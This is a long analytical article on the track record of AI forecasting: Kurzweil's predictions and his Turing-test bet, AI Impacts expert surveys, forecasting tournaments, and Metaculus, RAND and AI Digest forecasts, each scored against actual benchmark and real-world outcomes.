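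The graders also disagreed about how late a prediction could come true and still count as correct. Kurzweil expected supercomputers in 2009 to match the processing power of the human brain, which he put at 20 petaflops (20 quadrillion calculations a second). The fastest machine at the end of that year reached less than 2 petaflops. Kurzweil marked the prediction essentially correct because IBM was building a 20-petaflop machine to start work in 2012, while a critic he quotes called it "wildly, laughably wrong". Supercomputer performance was roughly doubling every year, so a three-year delay and a shortfall of about eight times were the same error. Under Armstrong's instructions for the 2019 predictions, a grader could overlook a small error in timing if Kurzweil had written "around" a year, but not if he had given an exact one.

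### Kurzweil's replies

Kurzweil wrote his defence in 2010, so he was answering earlier critics, not Armstrong or Luu. He accused those critics of selecting his failures. He said one had listed three accurate predictions and five false ones and left out nearly all the rest. This is a fair complaint about a short list of failures, but it doesn't apply to Armstrong's volunteers, who had the full set of predictions.

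He also argued that critics misread his predictions because technology had changed the meaning of his words. By "personal computers" he meant any computer that served an individual, including music players and phones, so he counted as correct his prediction that people would commonly wear them in clothing and jewelry. He argued that critics could also be out of date. Accurate dictation on a phone seemed far off to many people in November 2009, he wrote, but a month later a free dictation app was among the most popular for the iPhone. Some graders may well have missed new products like this. But he had predicted that people would create most text by dictation, which the popularity of one app doesn't show, and even he marked that prediction only partially correct.

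Kurzweil's main defence was that he had made his predictions by decade, while his critics had expected them to take many decades or never come true. If so, someone who was three years early understood the future better than they did. This is a good argument against a critic who said "never", but a weaker defence of the 86%, because Kurzweil claims that his theory makes the timing of technology predictable. An error of three years can matter, since a company that launches a product that early may fail before its customers are ready. By his own account, Kurzweil began studying these trends because most inventions fail through bad timing, and IEEE Spectrum used the same idea to help explain what Singularity University was selling.

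### The wager with Mitchell Kapor

In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. In this test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a machine tries to convince people in a written conversation that it is human. Kapor doubted that a machine could pass without a human body and human experience. The bet was the first on Long Bets, a website where people make public wagers about the distant future. The two men put up $20,000 between them, and the winner's chosen charity will receive it with interest.

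They agreed on detailed rules. Three judges each spend two hours interviewing each of four candidates, one computer and three humans, for a total of 24 hours. The judges then decide whether each candidate is human and rank all four from least to most human. To pass, the computer must meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges must take it for a human.
- Its median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three human candidates.

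The rules even define "human", to exclude anyone whose intelligence has been enhanced by a machine.

The wager is still open. In a 2025 experiment at the University of California, San Diego, people held five-minute text conversations with a human and an AI system at the same time, then judged which was which. When the researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, people picked it as the human 73% of the time. The result doesn't count under the wager's rules, which require much longer conversations, but Kurzweil could reasonably have claimed success if he had written only that computers would "pass the Turing test".

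The wager is easier to judge than a book because Kapor and Kurzweil both had to accept its written terms before either knew the outcome. Kapor had every reason to object to vague words like "common" or "routinely", which no reader could challenge before Kurzweil published *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The two men also agreed on who will judge and how, so neither can mark his own prediction correct. The result will still depend partly on the judges, since three others might reach a different decision about the same computer.

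In a film Kurzweil made about his ideas, an AI character named Ramona fails the test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. He argues that this outcome would still show that his vision of the future was essentially correct, but concedes that Kapor would win the money.

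## How accurate have expert surveys and forecasting tournaments been?

Kurzweil and the early institutes chose which forecasts to publish. In a survey or tournament, the organisers choose the questions, and many of the people who answer would never have announced a date in public. AI Impacts runs the best-known series of surveys. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, it asked researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences when machines would reach various milestones, including high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in the stricter sense that covers every task.

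| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of full automation of labour by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, then excluded people it had invited by mistake.

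Between 2016 and 2024, the forecast date for HLMI moved 19 years earlier. Together with the eight years that passed, this cut the expected wait from 45 years to 18. Most of the change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. HLMI has not arrived, so these revisions don't show which date is most accurate. But forecasters who use evidence well shouldn't keep revising in the same direction, and the HLMI date moved earlier every time. The three revisions, one of them tiny, are weak evidence that AI researchers have been slow to react to progress in their field.

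The sample may also be biased towards later dates. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Katja Grace, who led all four surveys, reports that people who had been undergraduates in Asia were less likely to respond in 2023 and expected HLMI sooner. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, since those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts samples.

Grace convincingly answers several common criticisms of the surveys. The invitations did not mention risk, most respondents were paid, and 95% of those who answered at least one question in 2023 finished the survey. This is good evidence that the surveys capture what AI researchers think, but not that the researchers are right. Grace sees little reason to consider the forecasts highly reliable and recommends treating them as rough estimates.

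### How the question changes the date

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) used two types of question about timing. Some respondents named the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. Others gave the chance that HLMI would exist within a set number of years, such as 10 or 20, and they tended to give later forecasts. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such differences in framing can shift the date by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same.

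AI Impacts combined the answers by fitting a smooth probability curve to each person's forecasts and averaging the curves. The average curve reached 50% in 2047, which isn't necessarily the middle respondent's date. Suppose half the respondents were sure that HLMI would arrive in 2030 and the other half were sure of 2090. The average curve would stay at 50% between those years, and any date in between would summarise the group equally badly.

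The definition affects forecasts even more than the framing does. AI Impacts asked some respondents instead when labour would be fully automated, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. This should happen no later than HLMI, but respondents in 2023 put it 69 years later, and those in 2024 put it 56 years later. The earlier date for HLMI is even stranger because HLMI covers all tasks, not only intellectual ones, which the blogger Zvi calls a very high bar in *AI Impacts Survey*.

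One possible cause of the gap is that AI Impacts asked about particular occupations, including one that the respondent expected to be among the last automated, before asking about all occupations. Thinking about surgeons may make people more cautious than thinking about "tasks". Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the 2024 survey still don't know why the gap is so large.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends pooling the answers about tasks and occupations and reporting a range. Analysed this way, the experts' answers give a 20% chance that automating everything would be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The range describes their uncertainty better than a single year does, but it can't be seriously tested for decades.

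Similar effects appear when people put numbers on unfamiliar events. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people were asked for a percentage. When the institute instead asked for a "1 in X" chance and listed some rare events for comparison, the median was 1 in 15 million.

### The milestones that have come due

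The 2016 survey also covered 32 narrower tasks, and some of the forecast dates have passed. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get an AI system to do it within a year, whether or not it chose to. This makes it hard to prove that a task was not feasible by its forecast date, because a laboratory might have been able to do something that it never tried.

| Task | 50% chance by about | Outcome |
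|---|---|---|
| Beat the best human players at new levels of the video game Angry Birds | 2019 | Late. People still won the annual contest against programs that year. |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | Roughly on time. The program Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player poker in 2019. |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-store employee | 2022 | Late. Robots were still much slower. |
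| Write simple programs in the Python language | 2024 | About three years early, with OpenAI's Codex in 2021. |
| Translate as well as a fluent person with no training in translation | 2024 | Roughly on time for most widely spoken languages. |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions | 2024 | Late. No robot had shown this ability. |
| Write a high-school history essay that would get a high grade | 2026 | About three years early, with GPT-4 in 2023. |
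| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for North American university students | 2050 | About 25 years early. In 2025 a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's problems, against 90 for the best student. |

Researchers tended to expect AI to be able to do programming, writing and mathematics later than it could, and they were too optimistic about physical work. RAND's panel had been too optimistic about both physical work and fluent translation, which it expected about 40 years too soon.

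This table is a selection, and it includes the Putnam because AI has already succeeded at it. A forecast that AI will manage a task by 2050 can't be scored yet if AI still can't do it. A forum writer posting as PatrickL avoided this problem in early 2023 by scoring the probabilities that the 2016 answers implied for that date. By PatrickL's count, researchers had expected about nine of the tasks to be feasible by then, and ten were. The forecasts would have been less accurate if all their timelines had been 50% longer, or shorter by a similar factor.

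The average Brier score, however, was 0.21, only slightly better than the score of about 0.22 that would have come from giving every task a one-in-three chance. The researchers therefore judged the overall pace well but could barely tell which tasks AI would manage first. PatrickL made the count shortly before GPT-4 came out, and a new count might show that they also underestimated the pace.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) also reports near-term forecasts from the 2023 survey. These gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could do each of two tasks without human help: build a payment-processing website from scratch, and download and fine-tune a large language model (train it further for a particular purpose). By late 2026 AI agents were doing much of this work, so both milestones may well arrive early. However, AI Impacts did not appoint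 a judge to decide when they have been met, and people could disagree about how reliably a system must succeed.

### Steinhardt's benchmark contests

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted forecasts that would resolve sooner and with less dispute. In August 2021 he and the forecasting company Hypermind launched a contest with cash prizes. Forecasters gave probability distributions for the best scores that AI systems would achieve on four benchmarks by the end of June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

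One of the benchmarks was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, on which the best score at the time was 6.9%. Another was MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. The median forecasts for June 2022 were 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU, but the actual scores were 50.3% and 67.5%.

The MATH forecast was only slightly better than assuming no progress. It was off by 37.6 percentage points, which is 13% less than the 43.4-point error from assuming no change. The forecasters had not expected AI to pass 50% until 2025. For June 2023 they had forecast 21%, and the result was about 70%.

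The 2022 result on MATH came from Google's model Minerva, which Google announced at the very end of June. By Google's own comparison, the best published score before Minerva was 6.9%. If Google had waited another week, the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic instead of far too cautious. The timing made the error look more sudden, but the forecasts for the following years were also much too low.

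The forecasters did better on the other two benchmarks. Scores for recognising actions in videos slightly exceeded the median forecast, while progress on correctly classifying deliberately altered images was slower than forecast. Two of the four results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on mathematics than they did, and suspected that most machine learning researchers would also have done worse than the forecasters. He couldn't test this because nobody had recorded researchers' forecasts beforehand.

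### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared specialists with experienced forecasters. Between June and October 2022, it brought together 169 people, including superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and biology. They forecast alone, then discussed the questions with others and revised their answers. The institute wanted to see whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether accuracy over a few years was related to beliefs about long-term risks. The first results showed no clear link between short-term accuracy and those beliefs.

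By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities each group gave to four results in AI. The QuALITY benchmark tests whether a system can answer questions about long passages of text.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
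| Score achieved on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score achieved on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. Minerva's jump in score on the MATH benchmark became public soon after the tournament opened, so forecasters could have taken it into account. They may have treated it as an exception and expected progress to return to its earlier pace.

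The Olympiad result was the biggest surprise. The median superforecaster did not expect gold until 2035, and the median domain expert expected it in 2030. OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of gold by then and experts 8.6%, for log losses of 3.77 and 2.45 respectively (lower is better). In the bet described earlier, Christiano had given slightly less than 8% and Yudkowsky 16%, so both did better than the superforecasters on this question.

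Gold was much less surprising by the time it happened. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points on that year's Olympiad problems, one short of gold. Forecasters in 2022 had to foresee both results, but by early 2025 they needed to expect only a small improvement. The four results in the table are also connected, because they all reflect the rapid improvement of language models, so they are weaker evidence than four unrelated errors would be.

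### Missing on AI and tying overall

Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations of participants' scores, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and could easily have been due to chance.

AI was only part of the tournament, and the superforecasters made up ground elsewhere. Experts expected faster change in climate technology as well as in AI, and there it didn't happen:

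| Measure in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, in millions of tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Superforecasters were too optimistic about both climate technologies, but less so than the experts. If they generally expected technologies to change slowly, that would have made their forecasts less accurate on AI but more accurate on climate technology.

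Small advantages on many questions can also offset large errors on a few. Suppose each of the four AI results had been the answer to a yes-or-no question. The superforecasters' average Brier score on them would have been 0.82 and the experts' 0.58, a total difference of 0.94 points across the four questions. Now suppose the other 34 questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. If superforecasters had given each of these a 2% chance and experts about 17%, the two groups' total scores across all the questions would have been equal. The institute calculated its scores differently, but its overall results can hide a clear difference on AI in the same way.

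Because the two groups tied, these results give no reason to prefer either one for forecasts on a mixture of subjects. The experts appear more accurate on AI benchmarks, but that comparison is based on a small number of related questions.

Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or around the 3rd percentile. However, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute says these rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. "No change" would have been a very poor forecast for MATH, so its overall success is weak evidence that it forecasts AI progress well.

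The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which would put it around the 84th percentile. There was weak evidence that it beat a forecast of no change, but no evidence that it beat a forecast that the trend would continue. Taking the median helps because one person's excessive caution tends to cancel another's excessive optimism. It can't correct an error that most people share, and most participants expected AI to improve more slowly.

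More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One asks whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. Making Bostrom the judge ensures that the question gets an answer, but people who disagree with his idea of AGI may not accept his judgment.

### A panel that answers every month

Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its launch paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes monthly surveys of what experts and the public believe about AI's capabilities, adoption and effects. The panel began with 339 experts, of whom 76 were computer scientists, 76 worked in the AI industry, 68 were economists and 119 worked on policy. It also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The institute plans to continue for three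 years and to repeat many questions, so it can score participants and see whether they change their minds as evidence arrives.

LEAP's experts have already underestimated progress on a programming benchmark. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them to predict the best AI score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The 2026 forecast will therefore be at least 19 points too low, and AI reached the score expected for 2030 about five years early.

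The test had only 15 hard problems, so GPT-5.2's score of 33% means it solved five. A reader pointed out that the four best earlier models had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 therefore added two problems to what AI systems could already solve. This makes the jump look smaller, but the experts were predicting the best score by a single system, and their prediction was still wrong.

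A longer-range forecast about mathematics may also have been too conservative. In that forecast, 23% of experts and 6% of the public predicted that AI would saturate FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very difficult problems, by the end of 2030. A benchmark is saturated when scores are too close to the maximum to measure further progress. In September 2026 the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that Epoch had declared the hardest tier saturated after OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on it. Unless the remaining tiers change that conclusion, more than three quarters of the experts were wrong by at least four years.

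Experts also gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially assist in solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. These are seven mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize, and only one had been solved when the panel answered. OpenAI claimed a result on another, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. The prize rules require publication and a two-year wait while mathematicians examine the solution, so it is too early to count this forecast as fulfilled.

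Experts and superforecasters disagree about what the panel said about AI forecasting. The fifth round included a question about when AI would outperform superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's contest between people and AI systems. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment objected that the institute's summary, published in February 2026, made the superforecasters sound more "bullish" than the full report did. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer.

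In July 2026, the institute reported only that AI systems had matched superforecasters, not that they had outperformed them, and even that claim is disputed. Dominus found that, as of 11 August 2026, no forecaster on ForecastBench had convincingly beaten the market prices that the AI systems received with their questions. A system can score well on these questions by staying close to the price, which requires little forecasting ability of its own.

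Most of LEAP's other forecasts haven't been resolved, so its overall accuracy is unknown. The forecasts that have clearly been overtaken are a biased sample, because a benchmark score can pass a 2030 forecast years early, but a forecast that is too high can't be proved wrong until 2030. Some questions with a deadline at the end of 2026 will help in judging accuracy. In one, the median expert expected people with no more than a year's experience to make up about 7% of new employees at the 15 largest technology companies, close to the share when the panel answered.

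It may be hard to tell from LEAP which kind of expert forecasts best. In the first three rounds, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave such similar answers that only 7.8% of comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and about 5% would do so by chance. Experts and superforecasters also mostly agreed. One useful exception is the share of US ride-hailing trips that will be in self-driving cars in 2030. The median expert forecast 20% and the median superforecaster 8%, compared with an actual share of 0.27% in late 2024.

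### Votes reported as probabilities

In its first round, LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The institute originally announced that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance and the slow scenario 28%.

Critics noticed that the institute had instead asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as "best matching" the general level of AI progress. They objected that a scenario can be the closest of three without describing the world accurately, and that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. For example, a pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

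Two invented panelists show how much can get lost. Eve is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of her colleagues to be impressed enough to choose "rapid", so she answers 23%. Frank thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so rapid that everyone will choose that scenario, and otherwise expects nobody to choose it. His average prediction is also 23%:

> 0.23 × 100% + 0.77 × 0% = 23%

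Eve and Frank give identical answers, but Eve gives rapid progress no chance of being the best match and Frank gives it a 23% chance. Their answers represent the same probability only if panelists will vote almost unanimously for whichever scenario turns out to be right. Frank also has to know to report an average, because he will answer 0% if he gives the single most likely result.

One of the report's researchers replied that the institute had chosen this method deliberately, because "rapid progress" has no official measure. The panel's later judgment can settle the question, and the institute can reward people who predict it well. He accepted at once that the results needed the words "best matching", but at first defended calling them probabilities. By late November 2025 the institute had changed its announcement, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose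 the rapid scenario. It later made the same correction in the full report.

The critics also thought the slow scenario was too fast. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some modern homes. Someone who expected almost no progress after 2025 had no suitable option. The researcher answered that "slow" was still the best match for such a person, and that some panelists had complained of the opposite, that AI had already reached that level. He defended the three short scenarios by arguing that a longer list would have tired respondents and made their answers worse. He said LEAP's questions about measurable quantities avoid this problem, though each covers only a small part of what AI can do.

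## How accurate have forecasting platforms and year-ahead predictions been?

Surveys and tournaments recruit their participants, whereas Metaculus lets anyone forecast and revise their answer until the question closes. Its Community Prediction is a time-weighted median of everyone's forecasts. Its Metaculus Prediction gives more weight to people with a good record and then "extremises" the result, moving it away from 50% (for instance, from 70% to 78%) to correct for common biases.

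*Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* (Metaculus, 2023) scored both predictions on the platform's resolved AI questions, 64 of which asked whether something would happen and 88 of which asked for a number or a date. Metaculus rescaled the range of each numerical question to 0–1, which makes the CRPS roughly comparable with a Brier score.

| Forecast | Brier score, 64 yes-or-no questions | CRPS, 88 numerical questions |
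|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The baseline forecast for yes-or-no questions is always 50%. For numerical questions, the baseline treats every value in the range as equally likely. Relative to these baselines, the Community Prediction has a skill of 17% on yes-or-no questions and 44% on numerical questions.

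### Whether 0.207 is "near chance"

Metaculus published its analysis partly to answer a critic who had found a Brier score of 0.237 on a smaller set of its AI questions and called the community's performance "near chance". What counts as a good Brier score depends on how predictable the questions are, so the raw score isn't enough to tell whether the critic was right. If every event has a true chance of 30%, a forecaster who knows this and says 30% each time expects a score of 0.21, and nobody could expect to do better, but the same score would be very poor on questions with obvious answers.

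Saying 50% every time is also a weak baseline. If about 29% of the 64 events happened, someone who answered 29% every time would have matched the community's score of 0.207 without knowing anything about individual questions. Metaculus did not report a comparison with such a rule.

The CRPS is even harder to read alone. If *y* is the result on the 0-to-1 scale, a forecaster who considers every value equally likely scores:

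> CRPS = (y³ + (1 − y)³) ÷ 3

The baseline scores 0.083 when the result lands in the middle of the range and 0.333 when it lands at either end, and lower scores are better. The community's score of 0.096 would therefore be worse than the baseline's if all the results had been near the middle. It is good only in comparison with the 0.172 that the baseline scored on the same questions.

Metaculus also ran a simulation, which showed that even if the community's probabilities had been exactly right, it would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time by chance. Metaculus concluded that this evidence did not justify calling the forecasts near chance. But a sample too small to rule out perfect calibration may also be too small to show that the forecasters had much skill. The numerical questions provide stronger evidence of skill. When Metaculus repeatedly resampled them, the community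 did no better than the baseline less than once in a thousand times. However, that baseline ignores any existing trend, and it is easier to beat when the question writer sets a wider range.

Extremising the forecasts, which makes them more confident, helped on the yes-or-no questions and slightly hurt on the numerical ones. A Metaculus researcher explained that the community had already been overconfident on the numerical questions where it did worst, and that extremising increased this overconfidence.

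These scores average forecasts over the whole life of a question, so a forecast that stood for two months counts twice as much as one that stood for one month. This matters because the last forecast before a question resolves is often easy to get right. On Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce a GPT-5 AI model in 2025?* (2025), the final forecast was 99.9%, and the question resolved "yes" that August. Metaculus set a separate scoring date in mid-March, about two weeks after the question opened, when the answer was less certain.

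### Benchmarks against everything else

In 2019, the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, with prizes for accurate forecasters. By June 2023, 69 of the questions had clear answers. Open Philanthropy (2023) scored the Metaculus Prediction as it stood when each question closed, using a version of the log score in which higher is better and a forecaster who treats every value as equally likely gets zero.

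Forecasts on the AI questions scored 0.701 on average, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numerical questions on Metaculus. About 70% of the AI forecasts scored above zero. The analysis describes this as narrowly beating chance, and suggests the average may have been lower because the AI questions were harder or because people put less effort into them. An earlier set of AI questions, answered by top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts, had averaged 1.766. That suggests AI isn't impossibly hard to forecast, but only 11 numerical questions in that set had resolved.

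Open Philanthropy also checked whether the forecasts leaned towards fast or slow progress. For each question it found where the result fell in the predicted distribution. If forecasters have no bias, results should land in the top half as often as in the bottom half. Across all 69 questions they did, but this was because opposite errors cancelled out:

- AI systems scored higher on benchmarks than forecasters expected.
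- Computing power grew more slowly than expected, and researchers published fewer papers in the fields the questions covered.
- Economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, also came in slightly low, but this could have been chance.

The analysis gives reasons to be cautious about concluding that AI was doing better on tests than in the world. Some of the computing questions were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with AI. The number of new papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field. Most of the questions also resolved before ChatGPT's release or soon after it.

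Forecasts that were too optimistic tended to be very wrong. When a result fell below the median forecast, it was more likely to be under the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. If the forecasts had been calibrated, four times as many results would have fallen between the 10th and 50th percentiles as under the 10th. Accuracy did not improve with the number of forecasters, which ranged from 25 to 100 per question, and it was no worse when a question resolved long after closing.

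Nobody appears to have published a newer accuracy figure for Metaculus' AI questions as a group.

### RAND's forecasting initiative

RAND also ran a public forecasting platform, which grew out of university programs at Georgetown and Maryland. On it, 3,433 people made about 200,000 forecasts about politics and technology, with AI among the main topics. The RAND Forecasting Initiative has ended, leaving an archive of 298 scored questions, but it does not seem to have published a figure for its forecasters' accuracy on AI.

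The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Artificial Intelligence* leaderboard ranks individuals by relative Brier score, which compares forecasters with one another, so it can't show whether the crowd as a whole did well. Of the top 17 people in a 2024 version, 11 had answered only one question. The initiative's *RAND’s 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (2024) reports that a selected group of 50 "Pro" forecasters consistently beat the crowd that year, but this result covers all topics together.

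The archive does give the crowd's last forecast for each question, so anyone with enough patience could calculate the missing figure. In three examples the crowd did badly:

| Subject of the question | Number of options | Chance given to the favorite | Chance given to what happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of new US-resident AI PhDs from several ethnic minorities | 5 | 32% | 9% |
| A country's rank for AI skills among LinkedIn members | 4 | 57% | 21% |
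| Share of news articles about AI that mention privacy and security | 4 | 49% | 23% |

In each case the crowd would have done better by giving every option the same probability. Three questions are far too few to judge all 298, and these three were about statistics that few people follow rather than what AI systems can do.

One of the platform's later questions was whether anyone would train an AI model with at least 10²⁷ calculations before June 2027. Its criteria relied on developers' statements and estimates from Epoch AI. If neither was available, the RAND Forecasting Initiative team would consult experts and decide. Metaculus recommends this kind of fallback clause, but this one depended on a team that the initiative no longer has.

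### AI Digest's survey for 2025

AI Digest, which publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI, worked with researchers from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, on a survey that asked people to forecast AI in 2025. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents after filtering (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*).

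The participants were an unusual group, recruited through AI Digest's newsletter, X account and contacts. According to Epoch AI, 73% had some experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, more than a decade earlier than the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys, although AI Digest's definition covered only cognitive tasks. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that HLMI would be extremely bad for humanity.

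Five of the questions were about benchmarks related to AI research:

| Benchmark | Best score given to respondents at first | Median forecast | Best score by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, where 1 matches an expert's reference solution) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real Python software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
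| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very difficult mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts were much better than those in Steinhardt's 2021 contest. On every benchmark, the median forecast was far closer to the result than a forecast of no change would have been. Its error was 57% smaller on Cybench and 98% smaller on FrontierMath.

The survey's median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, partly by luck, because it combined forecasts that were too low with others that were too high. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that it had scored about 24%, twelve times the previous best. The median forecast from before the announcement was roughly 30 percentage points below the eventual result, while the median from afterwards was about 10 points above it.

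Timing also affected individual rankings, because people who answered after seeing o3's results had an advantage unrelated to judgment. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Eli Lifland reports that his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo ranked 41st out of 413 overall but 8th among the 138 who answered before the results came out.

Respondents' forecasts were furthest off on Cybench, a test of hacking. Few respondents explained their forecasts, but some who did thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores because they would attract unwelcome attention. AI Digest had also told respondents that the record was 35%, not knowing that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured a score of 45%.

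Some of the results in the table are less certain than they appear. The RE-Bench score covers five of the seven tasks, and the strongest models may not have been tested. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so scores from before and after are not quite comparable. Epoch AI first reported the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the error of the median forecast.

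Respondents could also give a range they were 80% sure would contain the result. For the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of the ranges contained it. This looks like good calibration, but everyone was forecasting the same five numbers, so one surprising model could have made most of the ranges wrong at once.

### A risk category that disappeared

AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigned to its own models. OpenAI rated each model as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas under its 2023 Preparedness Framework.

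| Area | Rise in question | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Disputed |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Void |

Two OpenAI systems settled the first two questions within a few months. Then, in April 2025, OpenAI replaced the framework with one that has no persuasion category, so nobody could resolve the persuasion question. OpenAI said it would handle the risk in other ways, such as restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning.

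OpenAI still tracked biological and chemical risks, but its new definitions made the weapons question harder to settle. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues announced that it would resolve as ambiguous. In a later review, Epoch AI counted it as a "yes" because GPT-5.2 seemed to give meaningful help to people with only basic training, enough to reach "high" under the old definition.

The forecasts look good or bad depending on the ruling. The average Brier score of the median forecasts is 0.14 without the weapons question and 0.26 if it counts as a "yes", which is slightly worse than saying 50% each time. Such questions also depend on a company's judgment of its own products, so forecasters have to predict both what the models can do and what OpenAI will be willing to say about them.

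### Revenue and public concern

The two remaining questions were about AI's effects outside the laboratory, and the median forecast missed both by a wide margin.

| Question | Starting figure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

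Annualized revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by 12. AI Digest's starting figure was out of date because it included a number for OpenAI from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4 times, which would have given a forecast of about $22 billion from the correct starting figure, so the outdated one may explain about 40% of the shortfall. The rest came from underestimating growth. Revenue rose almost fivefold, while many of the respondents who gave reasons expected it to double or triple.

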